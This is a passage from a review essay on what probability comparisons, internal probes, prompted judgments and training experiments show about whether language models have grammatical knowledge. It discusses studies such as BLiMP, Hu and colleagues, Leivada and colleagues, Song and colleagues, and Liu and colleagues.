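*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two sentences. The first, "The key to the cabinets are on the table," is ungrammatical. The second correctly uses "was" in saying that a cabinet key was so badly rusted that nobody could get it into the lock.

The sentence about the table is ungrammatical, because the verb should agree with "key". People often make this mistake when a plural noun such as "cabinets" comes just before the verb. The sentence about the rusted key is correct, but it is long and says something unusual, so almost nobody will ever write it. Wang and colleagues cite a calculation that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives one of them 146 trillion times the probability of the other. (They name the correct sentence as the more probable one. This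 must be a slip, since they use the figure to show that models can favour ungrammatical sentences.)

A language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one, so probability is not a direct measure of the model's grammatical knowledge. In the lecture slides *What can language models tell us about language?*, Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", which makes the ungrammatical sentence about 64 times more likely.

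### Testing models with pairs

Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs. The best-known collection is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of a thousand pairs, each testing one kind of contrast, such as "The cats licked themselves" against "The cats licked itself". A program produced the sentences from templates, so some are rather odd. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. Warstadt and colleagues report that the majority of their volunteers chose the intended sentence in 96.4 per cent of pairs, while individual volunteers did so in about 89 per cent.

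Wang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with one to nine billion parameters. They averaged the log probability over the tokens in each sentence to avoid favouring short sentences. The models passed 75 to 80 per cent of the pairs, and the larger Llama and Gemma models did no better than the smaller ones. All six are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so these scores don't show how well those models would do.

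The average scores hide large differences between constructions. The six models almost never failed on "themselves" and "itself", but they passed only 64 to 72 per cent of the tests on *islands*, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. For example, English speakers can say "I know what the man bought at the antique shop" but not "I know what the man bought and the painting at the antique shop".

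A model can also score well for uninteresting reasons. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) tested simple programs on BLiMP. These programs are not plausible models of a speaker, but they could match neural networks trained on child-sized amounts of text. Because the sentences in each set come from the same template, a program can sometimes pass by relying on two neighbouring words.

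### Why pairs work and cut-offs do not

A perfect score could answer Katzir's objection only if a higher probability is evidence about grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) works out when it is. The paper assumes that a writer first chooses a message and then puts it into words, occasionally making a grammatical error. The probability of a sentence then depends on how likely people are to want to convey its message and on whether its wording contains an error.

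Call the chance of a slip ε, and suppose that it is small and about the same for every message. Nearly all the probability of a correct sentence comes from writers who meant it and made no slip:

P(correct sentence) ≈ P(message) × (1 − ε)

An ungrammatical sentence can only come from a slip. If there are K equally likely ways to go wrong, a particular wrong version has the probability

P(incorrect sentence) ≈ P(message) × ε ÷ K

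If both sentences express the same message, dividing one by the other removes the message altogether:

P(correct) ÷ P(incorrect) ≈ (1 − ε) × K ÷ ε

Suppose that writers make a grammatical error in one of every hundred sentences, and that there are ten equally likely errors. The correct sentence is then 0.99 × 10 ÷ 0.01 = 990 times as probable as any one of the incorrect versions. This ratio is the same whether the message is common or bizarre, so comparing the probabilities of a correct sentence and an incorrect version of it can reveal grammar.

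Now use the same invented figures for the two sentences about keys, and suppose that the message about the table has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the one about the rusted key 10⁻²⁰:

| Message | Correct version | Version with a slip |
|---|---|---|
| The key is on the table | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻¹² |
| The key is too rusted to fit | about 10⁻²⁰ | about 10⁻²³ |

In each row, the correct version is much more probable than the incorrect one. But a cut-off low enough to accept the correct sentence about the rusted key also accepts the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which is a hundred million times more probable.

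A cleverer cut-off would not help. The probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1, so no more than a million sentences can each have a probability above one in a million. In the same way, only a finite number of sentences can be above any cut-off greater than zero. English has no longest sentence, so infinitely many grammatical sentences must fall below it. A cut-off of zero would accept them all, but it would also accept every ungrammatical string, because a language model gives every string some probability above zero. So a model could follow English grammar perfectly and still fail this test.

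For a real pair, Futrell reports that GPT-2 gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". GPT-2 passes, but the ratio is far below 990. This may be partly because the mistake is unusually common. The two sentences also don't quite express the same message, since someone who writes "the key to the cabinets are rusty" probably means one key and has got the verb wrong. If people write about one key more often than about several, this difference raises the probability of the ungrammatical sentence.

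Hu and colleagues' own toy example has the same weakness. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. The researchers count the two strings as a minimal pair because they differ by one edit. But "The moon emerge" is also one edit away from "The moon emerges", which a writer is more likely to have meant, so a one-letter difference doesn't guarantee that two strings express the same message.

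### Testing the theory

Hu and colleagues tested their theory on about 280,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, but less strongly when their meanings differed more. The theory predicts this, since the two sentences share a message. However, they also share most of their words, so a program that only counted words would show something similar.

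More tellingly, the gap in log probability between the two sentences in a pair tended to be bigger when the gap between volunteers' ratings was bigger. The volunteers had rated the sentences one at a time. In English, this relationship was weaker when the two sentences were further apart in meaning, as the theory predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend.

Finally, the researchers pooled all the English sentences and measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen grammatical sentence higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. On this measure, 0.5 means no separation between the two groups and 1 means perfect separation. They tried plain probability and four adjusted scores, some of which allow for sentence length or for how common the words are. None of the five got above 0.75, although the same models passed about 80 per cent of the pairs.

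This fits the theory, but it would also fit a model with no grammar. The overlap shows that probability is a poor way to sort single sentences. Any evidence that the models have learned grammar has to come from the pairs.

Hu and colleagues admit that the overlap seems odd, because language models almost always write grammatical sentences. Their account suggests that, to write well, a model only has to assign the correct wording of a given message a higher probability than incorrect wordings, without comparing sentences about unrelated things, such as moons and rusted keys.

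### A glass of cold laptops

In 2024 Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther rejected this way of testing models as a double standard, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a better version of it. They took published probabilities from 13 models and looked for the cut-off that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Even the best cut-offs were right only 55 to 61 per cent of the time.

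Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) went on to test what else makes a sentence improbable. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, they wrote 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and gave each one four other endings. "Cold beer" is fine but less common, "water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is a strange thing to want, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. They reasoned that if probability measured grammar, "water cold" should have been the least probable.

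In all eight models tested, nonsensical endings like "cold laptops" were less probable than ungrammatical ones, by an average of 2.3 to 4.7 bits depending on the model, or a factor of about 5 to 27. Strange endings like "cold tears" were about as improbable as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more improbable in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare the usual method to detecting too much salt in food from the faces of people eating it. This works if salt is the only thing that ever goes wrong with the food, but people also pull faces at too much oregano.

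This is a fair warning against inferring bad grammar from a low probability. But it doesn't conflict with Hu and colleagues' account, which also says that a sentence can be improbable because nobody would want to say it. Changing "water" to "laptops" changes the message. When the message stayed the same, as in "cold water" and "water cold", the models gave the ungrammatical version a lower probability.

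The experiment also tested only one kind of grammatical error, and perhaps a mild one. Leivada and colleagues point out that putting the adjective after the noun is normal in Spanish, which the models had probably also learned. And with a comma added, "a glass of water, cold" is something a customer might say to a waiter.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as a fair comparison. Leivada and colleagues want people and models to take the same test. Hu and colleagues answer that a test should suit whoever is taking it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Hu and colleagues have the better argument on cut-offs, since they show that even a flawless grammar would fail. People also make mistakes when judging single sentences. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), which mainly concerns asking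 chatbots for their judgments in words, 80 people judged a set of difficult sentences with 76 per cent accuracy.

Still, Leivada and her colleagues have identified a limitation of minimal-pair tests. The researcher makes sure that the two sentences carry matching messages, then interprets the difference in probability as a difference in grammar. A speaker who hears "a green great dragon" can tell that it sounds wrong without this help. To find out whether a model has anything comparable, we have to look inside it for a signal that separates grammar from likelihood.

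### A signal inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a probe to test whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely likely ones. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and old books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deletion, for example, turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his, Nelly?" They checked a sample with another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which judged about 94 per cent of the damaged copies ungrammatical.

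They then ran the sentences through each language model and recorded its internal activity at the end of the sentence, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the language model's internal activity. Training sets the w's and b so that intact sentences score high and damaged ones score low, and it leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. Because the probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activity, it cannot learn much grammar on its own.

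The more demanding test used quite different sentences, including those in BLiMP, whose errors are much subtler than random damage. The probes passed 80 to 88 per cent of the pairs, compared with 75 to 80 per cent for probability. When Wang and colleagues mixed the BLiMP sentences together, the probes scored 0.71 to 0.79 at separating good sentences from bad, compared with only 0.58 to 0.62 for probability. Unlike probability, the probes therefore give a useful, though far from perfect, judgement of a single sentence.

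The table shows results for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, with an illustration of each kind of error:

| Kind of error | Pairs passed using probability (%) | Pairs passed using the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "The cats licked itself" | 98 | 96 |
| "These cat slept" | 91 | 98 |
| "The farmer know many people" | 82 | 94 |
| "Everybody has ever left" | 68 | 80 |
| "I know what the man bought and the painting" | 70 | 74 |
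| "He read one book and she read a few old" | 86 | 78 |

In all six models, probability did better on the last kind, in which a speaker leaves out a repeated noun, and at least slightly better on "itself".

A probe trained on randomly damaged sentences might only have learned to detect nonsense. To check this, Wang and colleagues used pairs of grammatical sentences in which one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probes were substantially worse than probability at picking the more plausible sentence. One would expect the opposite from a nonsense detector, so this result is the strongest reason to think that the probe picks up something closer to grammar. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and the test.

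The probes also worked to some extent in languages they had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues applied probes trained on English to Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, using four of the models. With the largest Gemma model, the probe separated good from bad Swedish sentences at 0.83, against 0.66 for probability. Other gains were tiny, such as 0.59 against 0.58 for Dutch with the smallest Llama model. In Russian, probability scored below 0.5, so it was easy to beat. When the Dutch sentences came in pairs, probability beat the probe in all four models. Probes trained on the other languages transferred less well, perhaps because the models had seen much more English.

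Katzir's claim that the distinction is entirely foreign to language models now looks too strong. A model trained only to predict text can contain a signal that tracks grammaticality more closely than the model's probabilities do, and tracks plausibility less closely. But the probe had to be trained on 50,000 labelled pairs to find that signal, whereas native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being given labelled examples.

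### From information to use

A probe can find information in a model's activity that plays no part in what the model writes and may just be a by-product of something else. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes as expected. The probe for pairs like "men and women", for example, could be used to predict the strength of a preference but not to properly control it.

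Subject–verb agreement has given clearer results. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2019) studied an older kind of network that processes one word at a time. To continue "The key to the cabinets" correctly, the network must store the fact that "key" is singular while it processes the plural "cabinets". They switched off the network's 1,300 units one by one and found two that were especially important for agreement over a distance, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. Other units, which tracked sentence structure, partly controlled when these two stored and released the subject's number.

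Switching a unit off shows that the network needs it, though the damage can have side effects. Adding a pattern of activity is a more specific test. Futrell describes work by Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), who found the pattern that marks an English subject as plural. Adding this pattern inside the model changed the form of the verb it produced, both in English and in other languages. That would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised which English words tend to follow one another.

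*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald, 2025) applied a similar idea to more complicated grammar. In the question "What did the man buy?" and the relative clause "the book that the man bought", the words for the thing bought come before the verb and leave a gap after it. Linguists generally treat the two constructions as closely related. The researchers ran a model on one sentence, copied part of its activity into its processing of another, and checked whether its prediction changed to match. They found that the models handled these constructions in similar ways, so an intervention that worked on one often worked on another. How well it carried over also depended on factors that a grammatical rule would ignore, such as how frequent a construction is.

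None of these studies tested Wang and colleagues' signal. Models may use number and gaps to choose the next word without ever using an overall judgment of whether the sentence is grammatical. This would not mean that they lack grammar, because speakers also have to make verbs agree whether or not they ever judge a sentence, and Scott-Phillips doubts that people have a separate sense of grammaticality.

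### Aeroplanes and birds

Some linguists object to all of these tests. *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* (Callegari and Simonsen, 2026) argues that linguists designed them to reveal human competence. When a person consistently rejects a sentence, a linguist can infer something about her grammar because there is already good reason to think that she has one. Language models do not acquire language through the same mechanisms, and the paper holds that they have no competence in the human sense, so the tests can measure only how well they perform.

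They are right that a BLiMP score alone cannot show human-like competence. But if "competence" means whatever people acquire in the way people do, models lack it by definition and no experiment is needed. Evans's test for tacit knowledge is a more useful standard because it requires a single internal state that helps process all the sentences a rule covers, however that state arose. Researchers can look for such a state by changing a model's internal activity, as Boguraev and his colleagues did.

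Katzir raises the related objection that models have no distinction between competence and performance. A person who writes "the key to the cabinets are" will often correct it on rereading, but he argues that a model's mistake shows that its knowledge is faulty. Wang and colleagues' results make this less obvious. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B passed 94 per cent of the subject–verb agreement pairs, while the model's own probabilities passed 82 per cent. So the model seems to contain information about agreement that its output doesn't fully reflect, unless the probe's higher score came from its own training.

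Aeroplane wings and bird wings both produce lift by pushing air downwards, so engineers can learn about lift from either, even though aeroplanes do not flap. Futrell gives a similar example from research on vision. Networks trained on photographs develop units that respond to edges, much like cells in the early visual areas of a monkey's brain, although the networks are poor models of vision in many other ways. This similarity helped researchers explain edge detection as an efficient way of handling the images that eyes receive. Futrell proposes using language models in the same way, as systems that share some properties with people but not others.

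Other linguists doubt that language has reached that point. The University of Maryland's *Maryland responds: linguistics and LLMs* summarises Philip Resnik's argument that language models are good tools, but that calling them models of the mind overstates the case. He finds the claim clearly false of the hardware, and poorly motivated as an account of the steps and representations that people use. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) criticise a "String Statistics Strawman", the mistaken idea that models must be linguistically uninteresting because they learn statistics from strings of words. The experiments on agreement and gaps support them on that point, since some of what the models learn is abstract enough to work across constructions and even languages. But the experiments don't answer Resnik, because nobody has shown that the brain stores "plural" in a similar way. Vision researchers could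 compare networks with recordings from individual cells in monkeys, but this isn't possible for subject–verb agreement, which monkeys don't have.

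## What happens when language models state or reason about grammar

Using grammar and stating it are separate abilities in people, as the English and Hungarian children showed. Researchers can look for the same split in a language model by comparing what it does in different situations, without assuming that it is conscious. When a model predicts words, it gives each sentence a probability. It can also answer a *metalinguistic prompt*, a question about language such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" Before it answers, it can write out intermediate steps, called *written reasoning* or chain of thought.

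A model answers questions by predicting words too, so the split can't be between a part that predicts and a part that does something else. It would mean that the model relies on different information when it answers a question about a sentence than when it writes one. (Probabilities don't capture everything a model implicitly knows either, since Wang and colleagues found a signal of grammaticality inside models that their probabilities only partly reflect.)

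### Asking a model about its own grammar

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 openly available models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP and 378 from articles in a linguistics journal. For each pair, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. They also asked the model directly, using eight prompts. Some prompts showed both sentences and asked which was better, and others showed one sentence and asked whether it was acceptable. The model had to answer "1" or "2" without first writing out any reasoning.

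Models often favour an option because of its position. A score may then measure this preference instead of knowledge of grammar, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) warns. Song and her colleagues likewise showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results:

preference = ½ × [log (P("1") ÷ P("2")) with the grammatical sentence first + log (P("2") ÷ P("1")) with it second]

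Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.2 when the grammatical sentence comes first, and 0.6 and 0.4 when it comes second. "1" is more probable both times, but by a wider margin when it is right. The logarithms of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's are 1.39 and −0.41. The preference is their average, 0.49, so the model passes.

All the models did better than chance by both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, and the larger ones did better when asked. The small models look a little like native speakers who can use their grammar but not talk about it, though they may simply be bad at answering questions of any kind.

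The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each method were right on 85 per cent of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would still agree on 74.5 per cent. The researchers found a kappa of about 0.25, which would mean about 81 per cent agreement in this hypothetical case. Knowing which pairs a model fails by one method therefore helps only a little in predicting which it fails by the other.

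A model's answers might still be a noisy report of its own probabilities. To test this, Song and colleagues compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models were nearly identical, differing only in the random numbers from which training started. If a model's answers fit its own probabilities no better than they fit those of a near-identical model, the fit may arise only because the answers and the probabilities reflect the same English.

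The researchers restricted this comparison to 294 pairs that were hard enough for the models to disagree about. A model's answers never had a correlation above 0.25, even with its own probabilities. The correlation was about as high with its twin's probabilities and only 0.03 lower with those of unrelated models. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word instead of the better sentence, also gave no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities.

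The comparison with twins is not very sensitive, because a twin's probabilities are so close to the model's own that they would fit its answers almost as well even if the model did consult its own. The result for unrelated models is stronger evidence, because their probabilities differ more and yet fitted the answers nearly as well. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger commercial models might do better. They also discuss work by Felix Binder and others, who found that models could predict their own behaviour better than other models could. But Binder's team had trained the models to do this, and Song and colleagues object that the study did not properly account for how similar the models were.

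Researchers cannot run the same test on people, because they cannot directly measure the probability that a speaker gives a sentence. But a speaker who is unsure about a phrase can say it to herself and notice how it sounds. The models' answers do not seem to come from such a check.

### When asking works better

If the two methods disagree, it isn't obvious which better measures a model's linguistic knowledge. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compared them using stress. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this general kind, marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals and italics, and tested 17 models with up to 35 billion parameters.

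Every model's probabilities favoured the right stress more often than chance. Small models did worse when asked to choose the right sentence, as in Song's experiment, but some larger ones did much better. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 4, chose correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. Pasternak suggests that models rarely put words in capitals or italics unless someone else has done so first. This would make all the test sentences improbable, whichever word carries the stress, and their probabilities less informative. When the question already contains both sentences, the model doesn't have to produce either.

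To test this explanation, Pasternak marked the stressed word with random symbols, which are even less likely in ordinary writing than capitals and italics. Accuracy generally fell more when it was measured from the models' probabilities than when the models were asked to choose between two sentences. Choosing was significantly more accurate in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from 5. But when the models had to answer yes or no about one sentence at a time, they did little better than chance. Native speakers judge single sentences all the time, though the wording of the prompts may partly explain the models' poor results.

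Pasternak offers two interpretations of the disagreement between a model's answers and its probabilities, and the experiments are consistent with both. The answers may draw on facts about language, in which case only the probabilities measure the model's linguistic ability. Or the answers may reflect how the model interprets sentences, while the probabilities reflect how it produces them. The second interpretation would make the disagreement less strange, because people also understand constructions they never use.

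The better method also depends on what is being tested. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models generally worked better than using their probabilities to test inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), giving instructions in the language being tested helped most for languages with little training text. A low score by one method may therefore understate a model's ability.

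### Models as linguists

Models can also do much harder things with grammar than choose between two sentences. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, updated 2025), Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes gave four models the kind of exercises that linguistics students do. In one, the models had to draw a tree diagram for each meaning of "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a woman expelled or that she wanted a plaster cast removed. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the results.

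OpenAI's o1, the only one of the four models built to reason in writing before it answers, drew satisfactory syntax trees for 63 per cent of the ambiguous sentences, while none of the others exceeded 33 per cent. On trees showing how a word such as "when" moves to the front of a question, o1 scored 93 per cent and the others scored 20 to 27 per cent. The models also had to work out rules about sounds from lists of 40 words in invented languages. o1 correctly described where the rule applied in 63 per cent of cases, compared with less than 14 per cent for the others.

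All four models nearly always answered that a test sentence was ambiguous, but every test sentence was, so a program that always gave that answer would have got full marks. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1 did better than the other models because of its written reasoning, but they did not test it with the reasoning switched off, and it differed from the other models in other ways.

One exercise was to add another layer of structure to "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." The reply was "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." This is grammatical (Nietzsche admired the philosopher, who wrote the prose, which expressed the worldview). Few people could follow it at first hearing, let alone say it spontaneously, but someone with a pencil and a rule for embedding clauses could construct it.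 Explicit knowledge can therefore produce a sentence that a speaker's intuition would probably reject.

Much of this explicit knowledge must come from writing about grammar. Beguš and colleagues chose a well-established theory of sentence structure partly because the training text was likely to cover it. They wrote new test sentences, so the models could not have memorised the answers, but they could have learned how to draw the trees from textbooks. Students also learn this way, but a linguist can then test an analysis against her own sense of which sentences sound right. Song's results give some reason to doubt that models do this.

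Invented grammars make it harder for models to rely on textbooks. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2025) had models rewrite 45 English sentences to fit each of nine grammars, changing one feature at a time. A grammar that puts the verb first, for example, turns "the cat caught the fish" into "caught the cat the fish". The models kept the English words and used labels for features such as tense and plural, so they did not have to learn any vocabulary.

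An instruction to put the object first is no more complicated than one to put the verb first, but the models tended to make more mistakes with word orders that are rare among the world's languages. The correlation was weak (0.29). They did worst on a grammar that combined several rare features. When asked to put "The children played in the park" into this grammar, GPT-4o-mini produced "park the in played children the", which is the English sentence backwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the order and nearly all the prefixes right when it had a summary of the grammar and four worked examples. Across all nine grammars, this help cut its average error rate from 54 to 15 per cent. GPT-5's rate fell only from 46 to 35 per cent.

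Taguchi and Sproat point out that a model doesn't need to have seen a language with a given word order, as long as it understands "subject", "object" and "verb" and can follow an instruction. The successes support this. The trouble with rare orders suggests that familiarity also helps, since the training text probably contains few sentences in such languages and few descriptions of them. Either shortage could explain the trouble, and the companies don't disclose what the text contains. The evidence is also limited, because the researchers ran each test only once and the hardest grammar was unusual in many ways at once. Still, models can clearly do more than repeat what grammar books say.

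### Written reasoning about letter strings

Even if written reasoning helps a model draw trees, it may not help with every question about grammar. Reber had found that looking for the rules of an artificial grammar could make people do worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked whether written reasoning could also make models do worse.

One experiment used 100 generated grammars of Reber's type. In each problem, the model saw 15 grammatical strings and had to decide whether a new string followed the same pattern. Half of the new strings were ungrammatical, with one letter changed, so guessing would be right half the time. The model either answered immediately or reasoned in writing first.

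| Model | Immediate answer (% correct) | After written reasoning (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 |

Seven of the eight models did worse with written reasoning, GPT-4o by 23 percentage points. The paper's summary reports a larger drop, 36.3 points, but this compares two different models. On a subset of 440 problems, GPT-4o got 94.0 per cent right when answering immediately, and o1-preview, which always reasons first, got 57.7 per cent. GPT-4o's 23-point drop is better evidence because only the instructions changed.

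GPT-4o's immediate answers don't necessarily show that it had learned the grammar. Changing one letter often creates a pair of letters that appears in none of the examples, so a model could do well by detecting unfamiliar pairs, as Perruchet and Pacteau's students did. Written reasoning might then make its answers worse because the model adopts a wrong rule, as Reber's participants may have done. Liu and colleagues suggest more generally that language is badly suited to describing such complicated patterns, for people and models alike.

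The parallel with people held only partly. Liu and colleagues tested models on six kinds of task where deliberation can make people do worse. Written reasoning clearly harmed the models in three of them, including recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions. Its effects were mixed in the other three. The researchers had expected models to differ from people on these three, because people's trouble with them comes from things like limited memory, which matters less to a model that can look back at the whole text.

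All of these models are old, and there seems to be no published replication with 2026 models. The result may well not hold for them. A model that reasons more carefully could list every letter pair in the 15 examples and check the new string against the list, which ought to improve its accuracy.

### Comparing models with human learners

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before answering, text versions of three experiments that other researchers had done with people. In one, learners met nine invented nouns. Some formed their plural with -ka, and each of the others had an ending of its own. The learners then had to supply plurals for new nouns. The table shows how often they used -ka:

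| | Five nouns with -ka, four exceptions (%) | Three nouns with -ka, six exceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 65 | 52 |
| Children | 92 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 5 |
| o3-mini | 76 | 57 |

The nouns with -ka were the most common ones, so 76 per cent of the plurals that learners saw had this ending in the first version and 59 per cent in the second. Adults and o3-mini roughly matched these proportions. GPT-4o and the children depended much more on whether most of the different nouns took -ka. (Hofmann and colleagues found nearly the reverse with -ity and -ness, so one should be careful about calling either habit typical of people or of models.)

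In the second experiment, made-up sentences paired certain small words with certain classes of longer words. People gradually got better at judging new sentences, but neither model did. GPT-4o accepted only about 60 per cent of the grammatical sentences, and o3-mini rejected nearly everything. The third experiment used Alamia and colleagues' letter strings and gave feedback. Both models improved with practice and found the simpler grammar easier, as people had. GPT-4o was more accurate than o3-mini here, which fits Liu and colleagues' findings, but the results on plurals show that a reasoning model can also come closer to human adults.

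Ma and Xu also asked the models how they had decided. After the plural task, o3-mini identified -ka as the regular ending in 17 of 30 runs, and GPT-4o never did. After the second task, o3-mini explained that, without any rules to go on, it had accepted only sentences that matched an example. This was accurate, but by Song and colleagues' standard it is not evidence of introspection, because o3-mini's earlier answers were still in the conversation and anyone who read them could have given the same explanation.

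o3-mini may have worked out some of the patterns explicitly before answering, so it is doubtful that Ma and Xu's term "implicit learning" applies to it. The comparison with people is also inexact. Ma and Xu treated each run as a separate participant, but they set GPT-4o to choose its most probable words every time, so repeated runs on the same material would have been nearly identical.

### Is prediction like intuition?

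Hinton's distinction between intuition and reasoning suggests that a model's immediate predictions correspond to intuition and its written reasoning to deliberation. Written reasoning does resemble deliberation in some ways. It proceeds one step at a time and can follow instructions in words, much like Smolensky's conscious rule interpreter. It can also be worse than an immediate answer at judging letter strings, as deliberation sometimes is in people.

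Song's models answered immediately whether the researchers measured their probabilities or asked them a question, yet the two methods gave different results. Calling both "intuition" would hide that difference. A model can state something about grammar without reasoning about it step by step, just as a person can blurt out a rule she learned at school.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how written reasoning affects social stereotyping. In one task, models matched words about careers and families with names such as Ben and Julia. A score of 0 meant no stereotyping and 1 meant that every match followed the stereotype. Switching on written reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18, but made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3.

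Apsel and Jones then used neutral words that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). When asked directly, the models rated the two kinds of word as similarly pleasant, yet they still tended to match "restore" with good things and "cause" with bad ones. Written reasoning did not significantly change this tendency in any model. If reasoning had weakened social stereotypes by replacing learned associations with considered judgment, it should have weakened these associations too. Apsel and Jones suggest that it instead brought out values that developers had trained into some of the models, which would explain why only the stereotypes weakened.

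A model that writes no steps is not necessarily relying on intuition either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing anything down when their underlying network is better at predicting text. Kahneman used 17 × 24 as an example of a problem that requires effortful thought, and a strong model that immediately answers 408 may be calculating internally. So even when a test forbids written reasoning, the model may not be judging a sentence by anything like a native speaker's intuition.

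A current chatbot can follow the order of adjectives and state a rule for it, so in this respect it is more like a Hungarian who has become fluent than like Mounk's ten-year-old. If asked why it wrote "little red house", it would probably give a version of Forsyth's list. That answer might be a fair description of English, but it would be poor evidence of how the chatbot chose the order.

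## What training experiments show about learning grammar from text

A chatbot's account of its own grammar is poor evidence of where that grammar came from. Researchers can find out more by controlling the text a network is trained on and testing what it learns. Their experiments are relevant to Hinton's further claim that, because models learn grammar without innate knowledge of language, nobody needs it.

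Hinton's reasoning works well against the claim, held by some linguists, that no general learner could work out a grammar from examples alone. A language model that learns English from text is a counterexample, or close to one. The reasoning works less well against the claim that children have built-in help, because they may have it even if a different learner can do without it.

Neither belief depends on whether people use grammar consciously. Hunger is innate and conscious, while people learn their accents but can rarely explain how they produce the sounds.

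### Which "is" goes to the front

To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front and asks, "Is the dog hungry?" A child who hears many short sentences and questions like these could learn either to move the first "is" or to move the "is" of the main clause. These rules give different results for "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain." Moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?", while moving the main-clause "is" produces the correct question, "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?"

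In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind. The children made various mistakes, but not the one that comes from moving the first "is". Chomsky had argued that children hardly ever hear the longer questions that would show them this rule is wrong. If so, they must be predisposed to favour rules about sentence structure over rules about which word comes first. This is the *poverty-of-the-stimulus* argument. Chomsky attributes the predisposition to *universal grammar*, a set of innate, language-specific constraints on the grammars a child will consider.

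Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz have disputed the claim about what children hear. Even if the claim is correct, whatever helps children learn grammar need not be specific to language. A child who tends to group things into parts, and parts into larger parts, might do so with actions and scenes as well as sentences.

### Can examples alone be enough?

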